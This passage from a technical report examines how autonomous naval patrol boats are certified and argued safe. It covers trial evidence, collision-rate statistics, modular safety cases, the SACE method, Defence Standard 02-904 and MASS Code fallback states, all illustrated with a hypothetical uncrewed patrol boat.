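
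The ship's commanding officer called the boat "fully autonomous", but following a programmed route requires much less autonomy than deciding how to avoid a ferry. It is unclear from the navy's account whether a person or the software was steering when the boat passed one. The week is good evidence that the boat, its controls and its camera feed can work in a British winter. It is weaker evidence about control from ashore, because the link worked only at short range from the ship.

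### More than fifty boats

Bain's figure of more than 50 boats certified at degree 3 by June 2025 seems to be the latest count, but the Royal Navy has bought more boats since. In March 2026 it announced a £12.3 million contract with the British company Kraken for 20 uncrewed boats for operations, training and development (Royal Navy, *Navy to buy 20 uncrewed boats as testbeds for future operations*, 2026).

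In November the navy commissioned its 1st Autonomous Squadron, which will initially operate Kraken K3 Scouts and Rattler training vessels. *Royal Navy commissions its first autonomous squadron* (Allison, 2026) reports that the squadron has around 180 people, as many as a Type 23 frigate, and works in two watches to operate around the clock. The navy has also launched a K3 from a warship and recovered it for the first time, according to *Royal Navy completes first shipboard launch and recovery of K3 USV* (Singsit, 2026).

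The navy commissioned the squadron while work on regulating and classifying uncrewed surface vessels was still going on. *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reports that Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament in September that this work with the Defence Maritime Regulator was continuing. Pollard added that the navy operates all its autonomous vessels within existing defence regulations.

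Issuing fifty certificates is an impressive administrative achievement, but it is weak evidence of safety because Bain does not give the hours these boats have spent at sea, how many other vessels they met or how often something went wrong. Certificates for uncrewed boats also cover different things. Lloyd's Register certified the minehunting boat RNMB *Hydra* under its code for unmanned systems. But it has supported certification of three other boats from the same builder, *Harrier*, *Hussar* and *Halcyon*, under the Grey Boat Code, which is meant to protect people aboard, according to the Society of Maritime Industries' *Lloyd's Register awards Atlas Elektronik UK the first UMS certificate*. A certifier could not tell from a combined total how many of the four had shown that they could avoid another vessel.

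Bain reports that getting conventional equipment to work at sea has caused as many technical challenges as the autonomy has. This matters when planning trials, because a day lost to a flooded connector produces no evidence about the decision engine. Engineers have also had to add many sensors to give a remote coxswain the awareness they would have on the bridge. The control rooms are modelled on those for aviation drones and have up to three seats, for a coxswain, a mission operator and a commanding officer. Bain expects this layout to change with experience.

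### Three routes to degree 4

According to Bain, experience so far has revealed three ways to get a vessel certified at degree 4. All three rely on a safe environment, a safe system of supervision and a tested vessel, but in different proportions:

| Route | Main condition | Freedom it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared range | No third party within 3 nautical miles, or the vessel has shown that it keeps to a time and predicted distance of closest approach. If either condition fails, an operator ashore or aboard must be able to take control | Autonomous operation while the condition holds |
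| Proven performance | The vessel detects uncharted objects at adequate range "and/or" works out how close they will come | Autonomous or supervised operation among other vessels |
| Independent simulation report | A Recognised Organisation has assessed how the vessel applies the COLREGs | The widest, apart from any caveats about places or situations |

Bain does not report how many vessels have used each route, so the table shows what the Naval Authority will accept but not how well the routes have worked.

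The cleared range is the easiest to justify because it keeps other people away. But it needs a lot of water, since a circle with a radius of 3 nautical miles covers about 28 square nautical miles and moves with the boat.

For the second route, Bain offers a benchmark instead of a fixed detection range. The vessel should detect objects at least as far away as a human operator could from its main steering position, if it had one. Applying this benchmark requires measuring how far away a human can detect objects. The patrol boat's team could tow a kayak towards the crewed version and record the distance at which the coxswain reports seeing it.

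Suppose the coxswain typically spots the kayak at 400 metres by day and 80 metres on a dark night, while the uncrewed boat detects it at 225 metres in both. By day the uncrewed boat falls short of the benchmark, even though it can stop in time. At night it does much better than the coxswain. But a boat that detected the kayak at only 80 metres would also meet the night benchmark, even though the patrol boat needs 171 metres to confirm a contact and stop at 20 knots. A sensible coxswain would slow down in the dark. The certifier should therefore compare the detection range with the stopping distance at the permitted speed, as well as with the coxswain's eyesight.

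Bain is also reluctant to name a single passing distance. The acceptable distance depends on the weather, the traffic, the vessels' speed and handling, the angle at which they meet, and nearby hazards. The submission also treats open and constrained waters differently, because narrow channels and traffic separation schemes have their own rules. A patrol boat shown to navigate safely in the open approaches would still need separate evidence for the harbour entrance, where a ferry may have no room to turn.

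An owner can apply for the simulation route at any stage of a vessel's development, so it offers the most freedom and could in principle start before the vessel has much experience at sea. Baker and Balfour would use simulation more cautiously, to find out which demonstrations are worth doing, especially for large vessels that are too expensive to demonstrate repeatedly. It could also replace much of the sea training a crew would get, with a day or two added to the sea trials for the final phase. But they hold that simulation "cannot be a final answer", because only live trials expose the vessel to the real sea.

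A day or two of sea trials would give the patrol boat 20 to 40 encounters. That is far too few to measure a collision rate, but enough to show if a simulator badly misrepresents something common, such as how yachts behave around the boat.

### American miles

The US Navy has sent larger uncrewed vessels much further. The Ghost Fleet Overlord voyage covered 4,421 nautical miles. In 2026 another vessel, *Sea Hunter*, operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego, according to a press release from its developer, Leidos, in Seapower Magazine (*Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group*, 2026).

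Leidos also reports more than 200,000 nautical miles of autonomous operation and 14,000 hours of "safe" autonomous operation across all its vessels and software. If both figures describe the same operations, the average speed was about 14 knots, which suggests more long passages than slow work in harbours. Leidos does not define "safe" or list any interventions or incidents.

Even assuming no collisions in 14,000 hours, the record cannot rule out a rate of one collision in about 4,700 hours, by the same calculation as for simulated runs. At that rate, the patrol boat, which would spend 4,000 hours a year at sea, would have a collision about every 14 months. Leidos's vessels may be far safer than that, but 14,000 hours is too small a sample to show it. The patrol boat would also meet far more traffic in an hour than a ship crossing the Pacific.

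Outsiders' knowledge of these vessels depends heavily on who chooses to publish. In October 2026 the acting Navy Secretary announced that the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* had deployed with a medium uncrewed vessel. Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, reports that Navy spokespeople would not identify the model. A month earlier, Leidos had identified it as *Seahawk* and listed its capabilities, including compliance with the COLREGs. The acting secretary also said that another drone boat, Saronic's *Corsair*, had rescued two airmen from a crashed helicopter in the Strait of Hormuz that summer. This is strong evidence that such a boat can perform a rescue, but a single case doesn't show how often it would fail.

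The Navy's current purchase of medium uncrewed vessels has at least included a formal test at sea. In May the U.S. Navy (2026) selected seven companies and offered each $15 million and a chance of production contracts if its vessel passed. By the end of September the Navy had chosen three of them, Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic, and planned to buy 30 vessels, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). The vessels will cost about $40 million each on average, according to Harper's *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M* (2026).

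Saronic's 180-foot *Marauder* went through more than 140 evaluation scenarios, according to *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026). Such testing is more systematic than a long voyage because the testers can choose difficult situations. But even if the vessel passed all 140 at the first attempt, and they were a fair sample of what it will meet, it could still fail about one situation in 47. Companies that did not win contracts also have less reason to publicise their tests, so the public record is likely to cover mostly the companies that did.

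In August 2025 the classification society ABS gave full class to an uncrewed vessel from the American company Saildrone, which told Janes that no other uncrewed vessel had received full class from any society. ABS used its rules for light warships, patrol and high-speed naval vessels, and added a notation for autonomous functions, including navigation, manoeuvring and propulsion. Full class is stronger evidence about the whole ship than a certificate for its unmanned systems alone but, like DNV's notations, it does not show how far away the vessel can detect a small craft such as a kayak.

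Class does not seem to have determined which companies could compete. Saildrone was not among the seven companies. *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Saildrone and Blue Water Autonomy sued, alleging that the Navy had unfairly excluded them. Saildrone may have offered a different design, so the case reveals little about how much weight the Navy gives to class.

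### Why 98 per cent autonomous is a poor measure

The Overlord vessel made its voyage at degree 4 for 98 per cent of the time or distance. This figure does not measure safety, because it does not show what was happening when people were in control. If it refers to distance, they were in control for about 88 nautical miles, which could have covered the entrances to port and every awkward encounter on the way, or just a routine test of the manual controls.

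The patrol boat goes out for 16 hours at a time, so at 98 per cent autonomy the supervisor would be in control for 19 minutes of each patrol. Avoiding a kayak might take one minute. The supervisor could therefore prevent 19 collisions in a single patrol, and the navy could still truthfully report that the patrol was 98 per cent autonomous and had no collisions.

The measure also penalises caution, because a supervisor who takes the helm early whenever a group of children in dinghies appears will record a lower percentage than one who leaves the software in control. The number of unplanned takeovers per thousand encounters would be more informative, with planned takeovers, such as those at the harbour entrance, recorded separately.

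People aboard can also hide weaknesses unrelated to steering. If one of the six people on the Overlord vessel cleared a blocked fuel filter, the machinery would seem reliable, but the same blockage might have stopped the engines in mid-ocean with nobody aboard. Baker and Balfour acknowledge that the crew may have been there because the vessel was experimental, but add that people are still needed or preferred in some areas. A trial meant to support uncrewed operation should log every repair, or forbid the people aboard to touch anything except in an emergency.

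### Civil boats at work

The best-known civil projects have kept people aboard too. Norway's electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* began commercial service in 2022 with a crew. That year, software steered the container ship *Suzaku*, part of Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, for nearly all of a round trip of about 790 kilometres with a crew aboard.

Smaller survey and inspection boats have gone further in removing the crew. XOCEAN's X-30 collects data for offshore energy companies and maps the seabed. Workboat365's *XOCEAN X-30 ROUV Certified to UK Workboat Code Edition 3* describes it as among the first few boats to comply fully with the code's provisions for remotely operated vessels. Boats can also operate without full compliance, because owners can seek an exemption from particular requirements or use a different set of merchant shipping rules, as the law firm HFW (2024) explains. Two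 similar boats may therefore be allowed to survey the same wind farm on the basis of quite different evidence.

One authority can sometimes build on another's work. The 24-metre *Reach Remote 1* has a Norwegian certificate, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) describes how the two countries' authorities found a way for it to carry out inspections in British waters. Navies that want to run boats from each other's ports will probably need similar arrangements. They would benefit from exchanging trial results as well as certificates, because a boat's record in a quiet fjord may not show how it will perform in a crowded harbour such as Portsmouth.

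The survey company Fugro has enough uncrewed vessels for Lloyd's Register to arrange their in-service surveys by fleet instead of contracting for each vessel separately, according to Ocean News & Technology's *Lloyd’s Register Advances Unmanned Marine Systems from Trials to Commercial Operations*. The aim is to reduce paperwork, but it could also produce better evidence. If the same cooling pump failed on three of the navy's ten patrol boats in their first year, a surveyor looking at the whole fleet would know to check the other seven.

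Records of machinery can be combined in this way fairly safely, because a pump wears out much the same way in any harbour. Records of encounters are harder to combine, because what a boat meets depends on where it operates. A survey boat that spends a thousand hours going slowly up and down a wind farm has probably met few kayaks, even though it has tested its engines, its radio link and its supervisors' ability to tolerate monotonous work.

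### Accidents and near misses

Outsiders seldom hear about accidents in trials unless a journalist finds out. In August 2025 Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and another ran into it and went over its deck. In a separate test, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water.

Neither accident involved a subtle point of the COLREGs. A stalled boat is one of the simplest obstacles, but an autonomous boat that had repeatedly passed textbook crossing tests could still hit one if its software lost track of the obstacle or never received the order to stop.

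The towing accident is the more useful one for the patrol boat's hazard log, because a panel could easily overlook what a boat's software might do under tow. The builder already has a lockable switch that stops anyone from starting the engines while a maintainer is working on them. The towing procedure should require somebody to use this switch before passing the towline, and the trials team should check that restarting the computer cannot override it.

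Serious accidents are too rare to measure progress with, so a navy can count near misses instead. Ten patrol boats that each had 20 encounters a day on 250 days a year would have 50,000 encounters annually. If they passed within 50 metres of another craft in 100 of these, the navy could estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent, and would notice if it doubled. It could not calculate the collision rate directly from near misses, because a slow pass 40 metres from a moored yacht is much less dangerous than a fast one 40 metres from a swimmer. But it could use near misses to find problems before they caused a collision. If kayaks accounted for 5 per cent of the encounters and 60 of the 100 near misses, the navy would know that something was wrong with how the boats detect kayaks.

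## How the parts join in one safety argument

By the end of its trials, the patrol boat has a certificate for its hull and machinery, a file of evidence about its decision engine, and records from simulator and sea trials. A certifier cannot approve each of these separately and conclude that the boat is safe, because they depend on one another. The evidence about the decision engine applies only if the boat still turns and stops as it did when engineers measured it, and the machinery certificate applies only if whoever steers respects certain limits. If either condition fails, the boat can hit somebody even though every document is accurate.

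### Fifty-five seconds

The patrol boat is doing 20 knots when a motor yacht approaches head-on at 15. They are closing at 35 knots, or 18 metres per second. The sensors detect the yacht at 1,000 metres, which gives the boat about 55 seconds. The decision engine takes 10 seconds to confirm the contact and choose a turn, and the boat takes another 40 to turn and get clear, which leaves 5 seconds to spare.

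Naval architects measured the conventional figure of 40 seconds in trials of the crewed version. But weed on the hull, extra batteries and a worn steering pump could easily make the manoeuvre 20 per cent slower. It would then take 48 seconds and the boat would need 58 in all, so the two vessels would meet before it was clear. The camera network would still pass all its tests, and the steering gear might still meet its standard. A coxswain would feel the boat was sluggish and turn earlier, but the decision engine would keep using the 40-second figure unless somebody updated it.

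The safety of the AI now depends partly on conventional manoeuvring data. The decision engine team needs to know the slowest turn the boat might make in service, rather than the best one from calm-weather trials. The people who maintain the hull need to know that the team relies on this figure. Otherwise, they have no reason to report a few months' weed growth.

With the slower turn, the sensors would have to detect the yacht at about 1,045 metres to give the patrol boat just enough time to turn. Slowing the boat to 16 knots would give it nearly 63 seconds and is probably easier, but the boat may turn differently at that speed, so the team would have to measure the turn again.

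It is also easy for two teams to rely on the same margin. If busy traffic adds 3 seconds to the decision engine's calculations, its developers can point out that the delay fits within the 5-second margin. If wear adds 4 seconds to the turn, the machinery team can say the same. Together, the delays total 7 seconds and exceed the margin.

### Claims, assumptions and contracts

In *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, Inge, Gardner and Brooking (two engineers from the Ministry of Defence's procurement organisation and a safety consultant) explain that safe components are not enough to make a ship safe, because safety emerges from how the components interact. The argument for the ship also has to cover how its systems work together to perform safety functions and how they avoid interfering with each other.

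They recommend a *modular* safety case, in which each major part has its own argument and the ship's argument refers to it. Engineers often draw such cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A diagram starts from a goal, a claim such as "the patrol boat is acceptably safe for patrols in the approaches". The team breaks this goal into smaller ones, using a strategy to explain each step, until every one of the smallest goals can be supported by a piece of evidence, called a solution. The diagram also shows the context, assumptions and justifications. Claims, Argument and Evidence is a simpler notation that works in much the same way.

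An *away goal* is a claim in one module that relies on the argument in another. The decision engine's module would have one about the boat's turn. A *contract* then records which claims need support, which claims in the other module provide it, and the conditions under which both hold. For the patrol boat, it could divide the spare 5 seconds so that nobody spends them twice:

| Part of the contract | Entry |
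|---|---|
| Claim the decision engine needs | The boat gets clear of an oncoming craft within 43 seconds of the command |
| Support from the machinery module | The slowest of 30 trial turns took 41 seconds |
| Conditions | 20 knots, full load, waves up to 1.5 metres, hull cleaned in the past six months |
| Claim the decision engine's team makes in return | The command comes within 12 seconds of detection |

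A contract like this makes it easier to replace a part. If the builder fits a different steering pump, the team can check whether the boat still turns within 43 seconds without reopening the whole safety case. Inge and colleagues describe the alternative, in which nobody knows what made an old piece of equipment safe, so it is hard to replace with anything but an identical one.

Modules also help the person who has to approve the safety case. British policy requires a representative of the operator to endorse it, and on a warship that person cannot sensibly sign a separate case for every component. Nor does every component need a detailed case. Inge and colleagues often find long reports on minor equipment, while accident investigations turn up problems that the safety cases for more complex systems had missed. They would let simple, low-risk items share a generic argument that the manufacturer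 is competent, the items meet their standards and somebody reviews their performance. This group could include the patrol boat's cabin lights but not its steering pump, because the boat's safety depends on the pump.

### York's method for the autonomous part

The University of York's SACE method provides a structure for the part of the argument that autonomy changes. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts with the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, then divides this into safety inside and outside a defined operating context. It also separates the parts of the argument that any system would need from those that are new or heavily affected by autonomy, a division close to Oliver's autonomy delta. Each of the method's eight stages ends with a section of the safety case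 in GSN, and the team may have to return to another stage because of what it discovers.

*Stage 1* defines the operating context: what the system does by itself, where and in what conditions it does it, and the scenarios it may meet there. This needs enough detail to avoid hiding differences that could affect safety. A shuttle bus, for example, needs separate entries for adults and children rather than one for "people". "Small craft" would be too broad a category for the patrol boat, because a motor yacht and a kayak produce very different radar returns.

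*Stage 2* looks for hazardous scenarios at each point where the system makes a decision. The team combines what is really there with what the software believes is there, then considers each possible action. Four of the patrol boat's combinations might be:

| Ahead of the boat | The software's belief | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak | Kayak | Slows down early | Safe |
| Kayak | Clear water | Holds its speed | Collision |
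| Clear water | Kayak | Stops suddenly | A ferry astern may hit the boat |
| Clear water | Clear water | Holds its speed | Safe |

The false alarm in the third row is easy to overlook if the team thinks only about missed kayaks.

In *stage 3*, the team writes a *safe operating concept*, which states how the system must behave to keep these scenarios from causing harm. Its requirements describe behaviour that can be observed from outside the system. For example, a self-driving car must keep enough distance from the vehicle in front to react if it brakes suddenly. That distance depends on both vehicles' brakes and the friction of the road, and Hawkins and colleagues want the team to validate and record its assumptions about these. The patrol boat's 43 seconds is the same kind of assumption. The concept can also include a *reduced operating domain*, such as a lower speed limit when a long-range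 sensor fails.

In *Stage 4*, the team breaks the requirements down, level by level, until each component has its own. The requirement to get clear of an oncoming yacht becomes detection at 1,000 metres, a command within 12 seconds and a turn within 43. The team must show that the smaller requirements together preserve the intent of the original. If the builder wants to use a bought-in steering system that takes 46 seconds to turn the boat, the boat must detect the yacht from further away, issue the command sooner or travel more slowly.

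Stage 5 covers the design at each level, including how it tolerates faults, handles the unexpected and monitors itself while running. Hawkins and colleagues warn that duplicating a component helps little if both copies share a weakness. For example, low sun would blind two identical cameras at once.

*Stage 6* examines what else the chosen design might do, because a system can meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous that nobody had ruled out. One prompt for this stage is "erroneous but credible". The patrol boat's misaligned camera mount fits this prompt, because a yacht shown three degrees off its true bearing still looks normal. After changing the design, the team has to repeat the analysis in case the change has introduced a new problem.

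*Stage 7* deals with what happens outside the operating context. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a ship that can navigate itself only where the channel is wide enough. If the channel's width varies, the ship may repeatedly hand control to its crew and take it back. It could keep control for too long as the channel narrows, or give it up when the crew are not ready. The team needs a *minimum risk strategy* for such cases, which may include a handover to a person. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over an automated car.

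Handover would be too slow for the patrol boat. If its slowest supervisor again needs 45 seconds to react, and the boat takes 43 seconds to get clear, the supervisor would have to know about the yacht when it is nearly 1,600 metres away. The software detects it only at 1,000 metres, so the boat needs a strategy it can carry out by itself.

In *Stage 8*, the team gathers evidence that the system meets its requirements, through testing, mathematical proof or both. The team has to justify how well its tests cover the operating context and how closely the test conditions resemble it. York revised this stage in particular in July 2026.

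SACE would give the patrol boat's builder a thorough argument about the boat's autonomy, but it assumes that someone else is dealing with conventional hazards at the same time. It also covers only a single system, stops before that system enters service, and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" from elsewhere. The builder still has to bring the hull and autonomy teams together. Stage 4 is a good time to do this, because the steering gear then gets a requirement that its designers may not know about.

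### The control centre is part of the boat

A fire in an office ashore could leave all ten patrol boats without their supervisor. A safety case for one boat could easily treat this risk as outside its scope. Twomey's York doctoral thesis, *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure* (2025), extends the argument to everything that supports the safe operation of a vessel's autonomous or remotely controlled functions, including physical and digital assets. Twomey calls this the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure.

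The thesis proposes four linked models. A lifecycle model takes the team from the goal and concept through hazard analysis, operation and repair to disposal. A safety process model and a "design envelope" support it, and the fourth model sets out five layers of protection. For the office fire, the navy might fill the layers like this:

1. *Prevent the deviation.* Keep batteries and other fire risks out of the control room.
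2. *Detect and control it.* Fit smoke alarms and train the supervisors to use an extinguisher.
3. *Activate engineered safety features.* Transfer the boats to a second centre, or have them enter a fallback state if nobody takes over.
4. *Limit the consequences.* Make sure that ten boats do not all stop in the ferry lane.
5. *Call for outside help.* Ask the harbour authority to warn other traffic.

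The fourth layer would be the easiest to miss. Stopping may be safe for one boat, but ten boats stopped in the same approaches could create a hazard that analysts would not find by studying one boat alone.

Twomey applies the framework to four cases: navigation lights, anchoring, a fire in a control centre and a loss of situational awareness. The thesis also includes an evaluation by independent reviewers. Together, the cases and the evaluation are a reasonable test of whether engineers can use the framework, but they cannot show how much safer the resulting ships would be. Twomey acknowledges the shortage of evidence in this field. He notes that crewless ships remove the danger to seafarers, but that the broader claim of improved safety from autonomy remains unverified.

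The IMO Code already contains a contract of sorts between ship and shore. The record attached to a control centre's certificate must describe the centre's operational restrictions, its communications infrastructure and the quality of service that the administration has accepted. If the centre's certificate lapses, the administration should review the effect on the ship's certificate and on the centre's certificates for other ships. A navy would do well to copy this rule, because when a patrol boat's safety depends on a supervisor, the basis for the boat's certificate changes if the supervisor's radio equipment fails its survey.

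### Finding the parts that matter most

A modular case for a large ship could have thousands of claims. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 02-904 (2023) sets out a way to find the most important ones. According to Gardner, Brooking and Inge (2024), in *Safety Critical Items in naval systems*, the ministry wanted the standard because many safety cases for British surface ships relied heavily on compliance with codes and did not clearly argue that the ship was safe to operate.

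The standard defines a *safety critical item* as any part that protects against certain major accidents, or whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to them. It can be a structure, a system, a component or software. The team goes through the hazard log, picks out the major accidents and identifies the items involved. Each item then gets a performance standard. For the patrol boat's steering gear, its five headings might contain the following:

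- **Functionality:** turn the boat clear of an oncoming craft within 43 seconds
- **Availability:** whenever the boat is under way
- **Reliability:** a maximum number of failures per thousand turns
- **Survivability:** keep working for a stated time after a fire in the engine room
- **Interdependence:** needs hydraulic pressure and electrical power, and a command within 12 seconds of detection

A verification scheme checks that the item is initially suitable and remains suitable. The last heading is especially useful here because it puts the contract with the decision engine into a document that the steering gear's maintainers will read.

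The ministry tried the approach on a landing craft, the LCU Mk10. One hazard was *broaching*, in which waves turn a craft sideways. The critical items included an anchor, its winch and the hydraulics that drove the winch. Gardner and colleagues consider the trial successful, though they ran into difficulties that the patrol boat would probably share. Nobody had recorded how often parts failed, engineers had changed the design without always updating the drawings, and some inspection records existed only at the organisations that had done the inspections. Some people also resisted the standard because they did not see the need for it. The trial is decent evidence that the approach works on a simple crewed craft, but it did not test the approach on a decision engine, because the LCU Mk10 had none.

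The definition also fits uncrewed boats badly. It covers accidents that could kill several people, so an item that protects only a lone swimmer may not qualify. Gardner and colleagues expected the Naval Ship Code to adopt a related definition of an "essential safety function", which concerns significant risk to the ship or to "several persons onboard", but the patrol boat usually has nobody on board. A navy applying either definition to such a boat should also include anything whose failure could kill one person outside the boat.

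A second standard, IEC 63187 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers projects in which many suppliers work at different levels. It is based on the usual processes of systems engineering. Safety objectives for the whole system become requirements on its parts, and a team that finds a hazard it cannot manage alone passes it back up. If the steering engineers found that their pump overheats after six hard turns in a row, adding a line to their own manual would not solve the problem, because the planner controls how often the boat turns. Under IEC 63187, they would pass the problem to whoever is responsible for the whole boat, who could fit a larger pump or limit the planner.

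The standard is not yet in force. Voting on the draft of its first part, IEC's *Systems engineering* (2025), closed in November 2025. The German standards body DIN issued its *Systems engineering* (2026) in August, still as a draft, and the European edition is listed for publication in April 2027. The patrol boat's team can use the idea of passing hazards upwards, but it cannot yet claim compliance with the standard.

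### When a fault forces a fallback

Contracts describe the boat as it should be, but equipment at sea often falls short of that. The MASS Code has a useful scheme for deciding what to do when it does. Designers use a risk assessment to define an operational design domain for each autonomous or remotely controlled system. The domain covers the conditions in which the system works safely, foreseeable malfunctions and how much human involvement the system needs. The system should be able to detect whether it is inside its domain.

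The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which includes the design domains of all the relevant systems, the area of operation, traffic, radio coverage, weather limits and the division of tasks between people and software. The envelope has to state which combinations of systems are good enough, and in what conditions, because it cannot simply be the overlap of all the domains. The patrol boat's ordinary cameras work by day and its thermal camera is for the night, so a strict overlap might leave no hour at which the boat could sail.

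When one system leaves its domain, the ship is in a *degraded state*, provided it can still operate within its envelope. It needs a fallback state only when it cannot. For the patrol boat's steering, the difference might look like this:

| State | Example |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | A turn takes 40 seconds and the boat patrols at 20 knots |
| Degraded state | A turn takes 48 seconds. The envelope allows for this at up to 16 knots, so the boat slows down |
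| Fallback state | The steering jams, so no speed is within the envelope. The boat stops and anchors |
| Contingency plan | The anchor drags and the boat drifts towards the ferry lane. The supervisor calls a tug and warns other vessels |
| Unsafe state | A turn takes 48 seconds, but nobody has measured it and the boat carries on at 20 knots |

The last row shows why each system needs to detect when it has left its domain. The boat has a good response to slow steering but can use it only if it detects that the steering is slow, which it could do by timing every turn.

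Designers must assess the risks of each fallback state and be able to test it. The IMO Code says that, depending on those risks, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time. Fallback states that seem independent may rely on the same systems. If the first fallback is to leave the ferry lane and the second is to anchor, jammed steering rules out the first, but a power failure may rule out both if the anchor winch is electric.

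The Code uses the term "fallback state" slightly inconsistently. Its chapter on system design applies the term to carrying on at reduced performance, but the chapter on operations would call this a degraded state if the ship was still within its envelope. A navy that borrows the scheme should follow the operations chapter's usage throughout. Otherwise one engineer may report that the boat is "in fallback" at 16 knots while another assumes that it is at anchor.

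An owner could also abuse the scheme by writing so many degraded states into the envelope that the boat almost never has to stop. The certifier should insist on separate evidence for each state. For example, the row for 48-second turns is acceptable only if somebody has deliberately slowed the steering, run the boat at 16 knots and shown that it still gets clear.

### Who makes which claim?

The whole argument for the patrol boat now has six main claims. Each depends on at least one assumption about another part of the boat or about the way the navy uses it:

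| Claim | Main evidence | What it depends on | Who argues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hull stays afloat and upright | Code certificate, inclining test | The software slows down in steep seas | Platform team |
| The boat gets clear within 43 seconds of a command | Manoeuvring trials | Load, hull condition, steering pressure | Platform team |
| The sensors detect a yacht at 1,000 metres and a kayak at 225 | Network tests, trials with towed targets | Aligned cameras, a healthy radar, stated visibility | Platform team |
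| The decision engine orders a safe manoeuvre in time | Simulation, proof of the monitor | The two claims above | Platform team |
| The supervisor can take control when the plan requires it | Timed exercises, survey of the control centre | A working link, not too many boats at once | Operator, with equipment data from the platform team |
| The boat patrols only where and when the other claims hold | Orders, schedules, traffic counts | Accurate limits from the platform team | Operator |

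The last column was a problem for the Autonomous Pacific 24 because its platform team had to argue that the boat was safe for other people on the water. For military drones, the operating side manages the risk to third parties, according to Baker and Balfour.

Under their proposed division, the platform team would show that the autonomous system behaves predictably when nobody is directly controlling it. The team would also show that operators can use the boat safely because they have either enough awareness of its surroundings for the planned operations or adequate fail-safes if it goes out of control. The operator would remain responsible for harm to people, including third parties.

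This is a sensible starting point, but "predictably" is too weak, because a boat that never detects kayaks is predictable. Neither the platform team nor the operator can work out the risk to kayakers alone. The platform team should have to state how well the boat performs in defined conditions, and the operator should have to show that those conditions apply.

Suppose the platform team shows that the boat hits fewer than one in 4,000 of the unlit kayaks it meets at night. From traffic counts, the operator expects each boat to meet ten a year. Together these figures mean less than one collision in 400 years per boat, or one in 40 years for the fleet of ten. If the navy moves the patrols to an hour when three times as many kayaks are out, the limit for the fleet rises to one in about 13 years, even though the boats are unchanged. Neither party could have calculated this alone, because the platform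 team could not have known about the new schedule and the operator needed the platform team's figure.

Someone must also be responsible for the combined result. The operator's representative is the natural choice, because British policy already requires that person to endorse the safety case. They would need to see the full calculation, including both teams' figures, and have the authority to cancel a patrol when one of the figures is no longer valid.

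### How a tidy argument can mislead

Critics of safety cases include Leveson, who developed STPA, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. According to Inge and colleagues, both complain that people writing a safety case tend to assume its conclusion is true and look for evidence to support it. Inge and colleagues add that the writers are often consultants with little access to the design or to the people who use it. GSN does not solve these problems, and a neat diagram may make them worse, because a box with a document number under it looks finished even if nobody has read the document.

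Their remedy is to demand details. A case that relies on "documentation" to control a hazard has to identify the document, and somebody has to check that it contains the right instruction for that system. For the patrol boat, it would also help to have a second team try to prove the case wrong. The team might spend a week trying to make a turn take longer than 43 seconds, with a full fuel tank, a following sea and cold hydraulic oil. If they succeed, the builder will learn something a reviewer reading the diagram would have missed.

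Contracts have a different weakness because they cover only the interactions somebody thought of. For example, the patrol boat's steering pump and radar might share a power supply. In a hard turn, the pump draws so much current that the radar restarts and detects nothing for eight seconds. The boat avoids the yacht as planned, then hits a kayak on its new course that the radar would otherwise have detected. The contract about the manoeuvre still held, because the turn took less than 43 seconds and the radar had passed its tests.

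The MASS Code partly addresses this. Under it, a team assessing one function should consider the consequences for others and allow for events that affect several systems at once. Analysis under the interdependence heading in Defence Standard 02-904 should reveal the shared power supply, and an STPA of the whole boat might too. Trials can find faults that all of these miss, but only if the team runs all the systems together; a steering trial with the radar off would not have found this one.

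Modularity can also make the argument look stronger than it is. If the boat's case relies on 20 contracts and the team is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all 20 hold is only about 36 per cent, assuming that they are independent. They may not be independent, because several contracts can rely on the same data. If someone has entered the wrong weight for the boat, the figures for stability, stopping and turning could all be wrong. A reviewer who checks each module separately might find the same weight in all three and be reassured.

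A safety case written as one long document relies on the same 20 assumptions as a modular one, but makes them harder to find. Having them in a list helps only if the team uses it. The team could rank the contracts by margin, smallest first, and measure the tightest ones directly. On the patrol boat, the turn would rank near the top because its slowest trial was only 2 seconds within the time limit. A contract with so little margin needs more trials, or a lower speed limit until the team has done them.

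## How software updates and new missions affect the evidence

The patrol boat's safety case describes the boat as it was when the team finished testing it. Within a year the builder will probably have updated the software several times, and the navy may want to send the boat somewhere else. Repeating all the work after every change would be very expensive, but if the team repeated none of it, the evidence would be out of date. The team therefore has to work out which claims each change affects.

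*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) offers a useful way to assess how these changes affect the evidence, although it is not about ships. Test evidence comes from a particular version of a system, in particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures. It supports a claim about the system in service only as far as all four match the system's actual use. A software update changes the version. A move to another port changes the conditions, and the sampled encounters may no longer be typical.

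### Four changes to the patrol boat

| Change | Evidence that usually still holds | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| A sharper camera | Hull, stopping and turning | Detection distance, time to confirm a contact, camera alignment |
| A retrained camera network | Hull, stopping and turning, the monitor's logic | Detection of every kind of craft, simulator results that assumed the old network's errors |
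| Patrols from a foreign port | Hull, stopping and turning in similar waters, the monitor's logic | Traffic counts, coverage of the training data, radio coverage, collision rate |
| A second boat for the same supervisor | Everything that does not rely on the supervisor | Reaction time, handling of alarms, capacity of the radio link |

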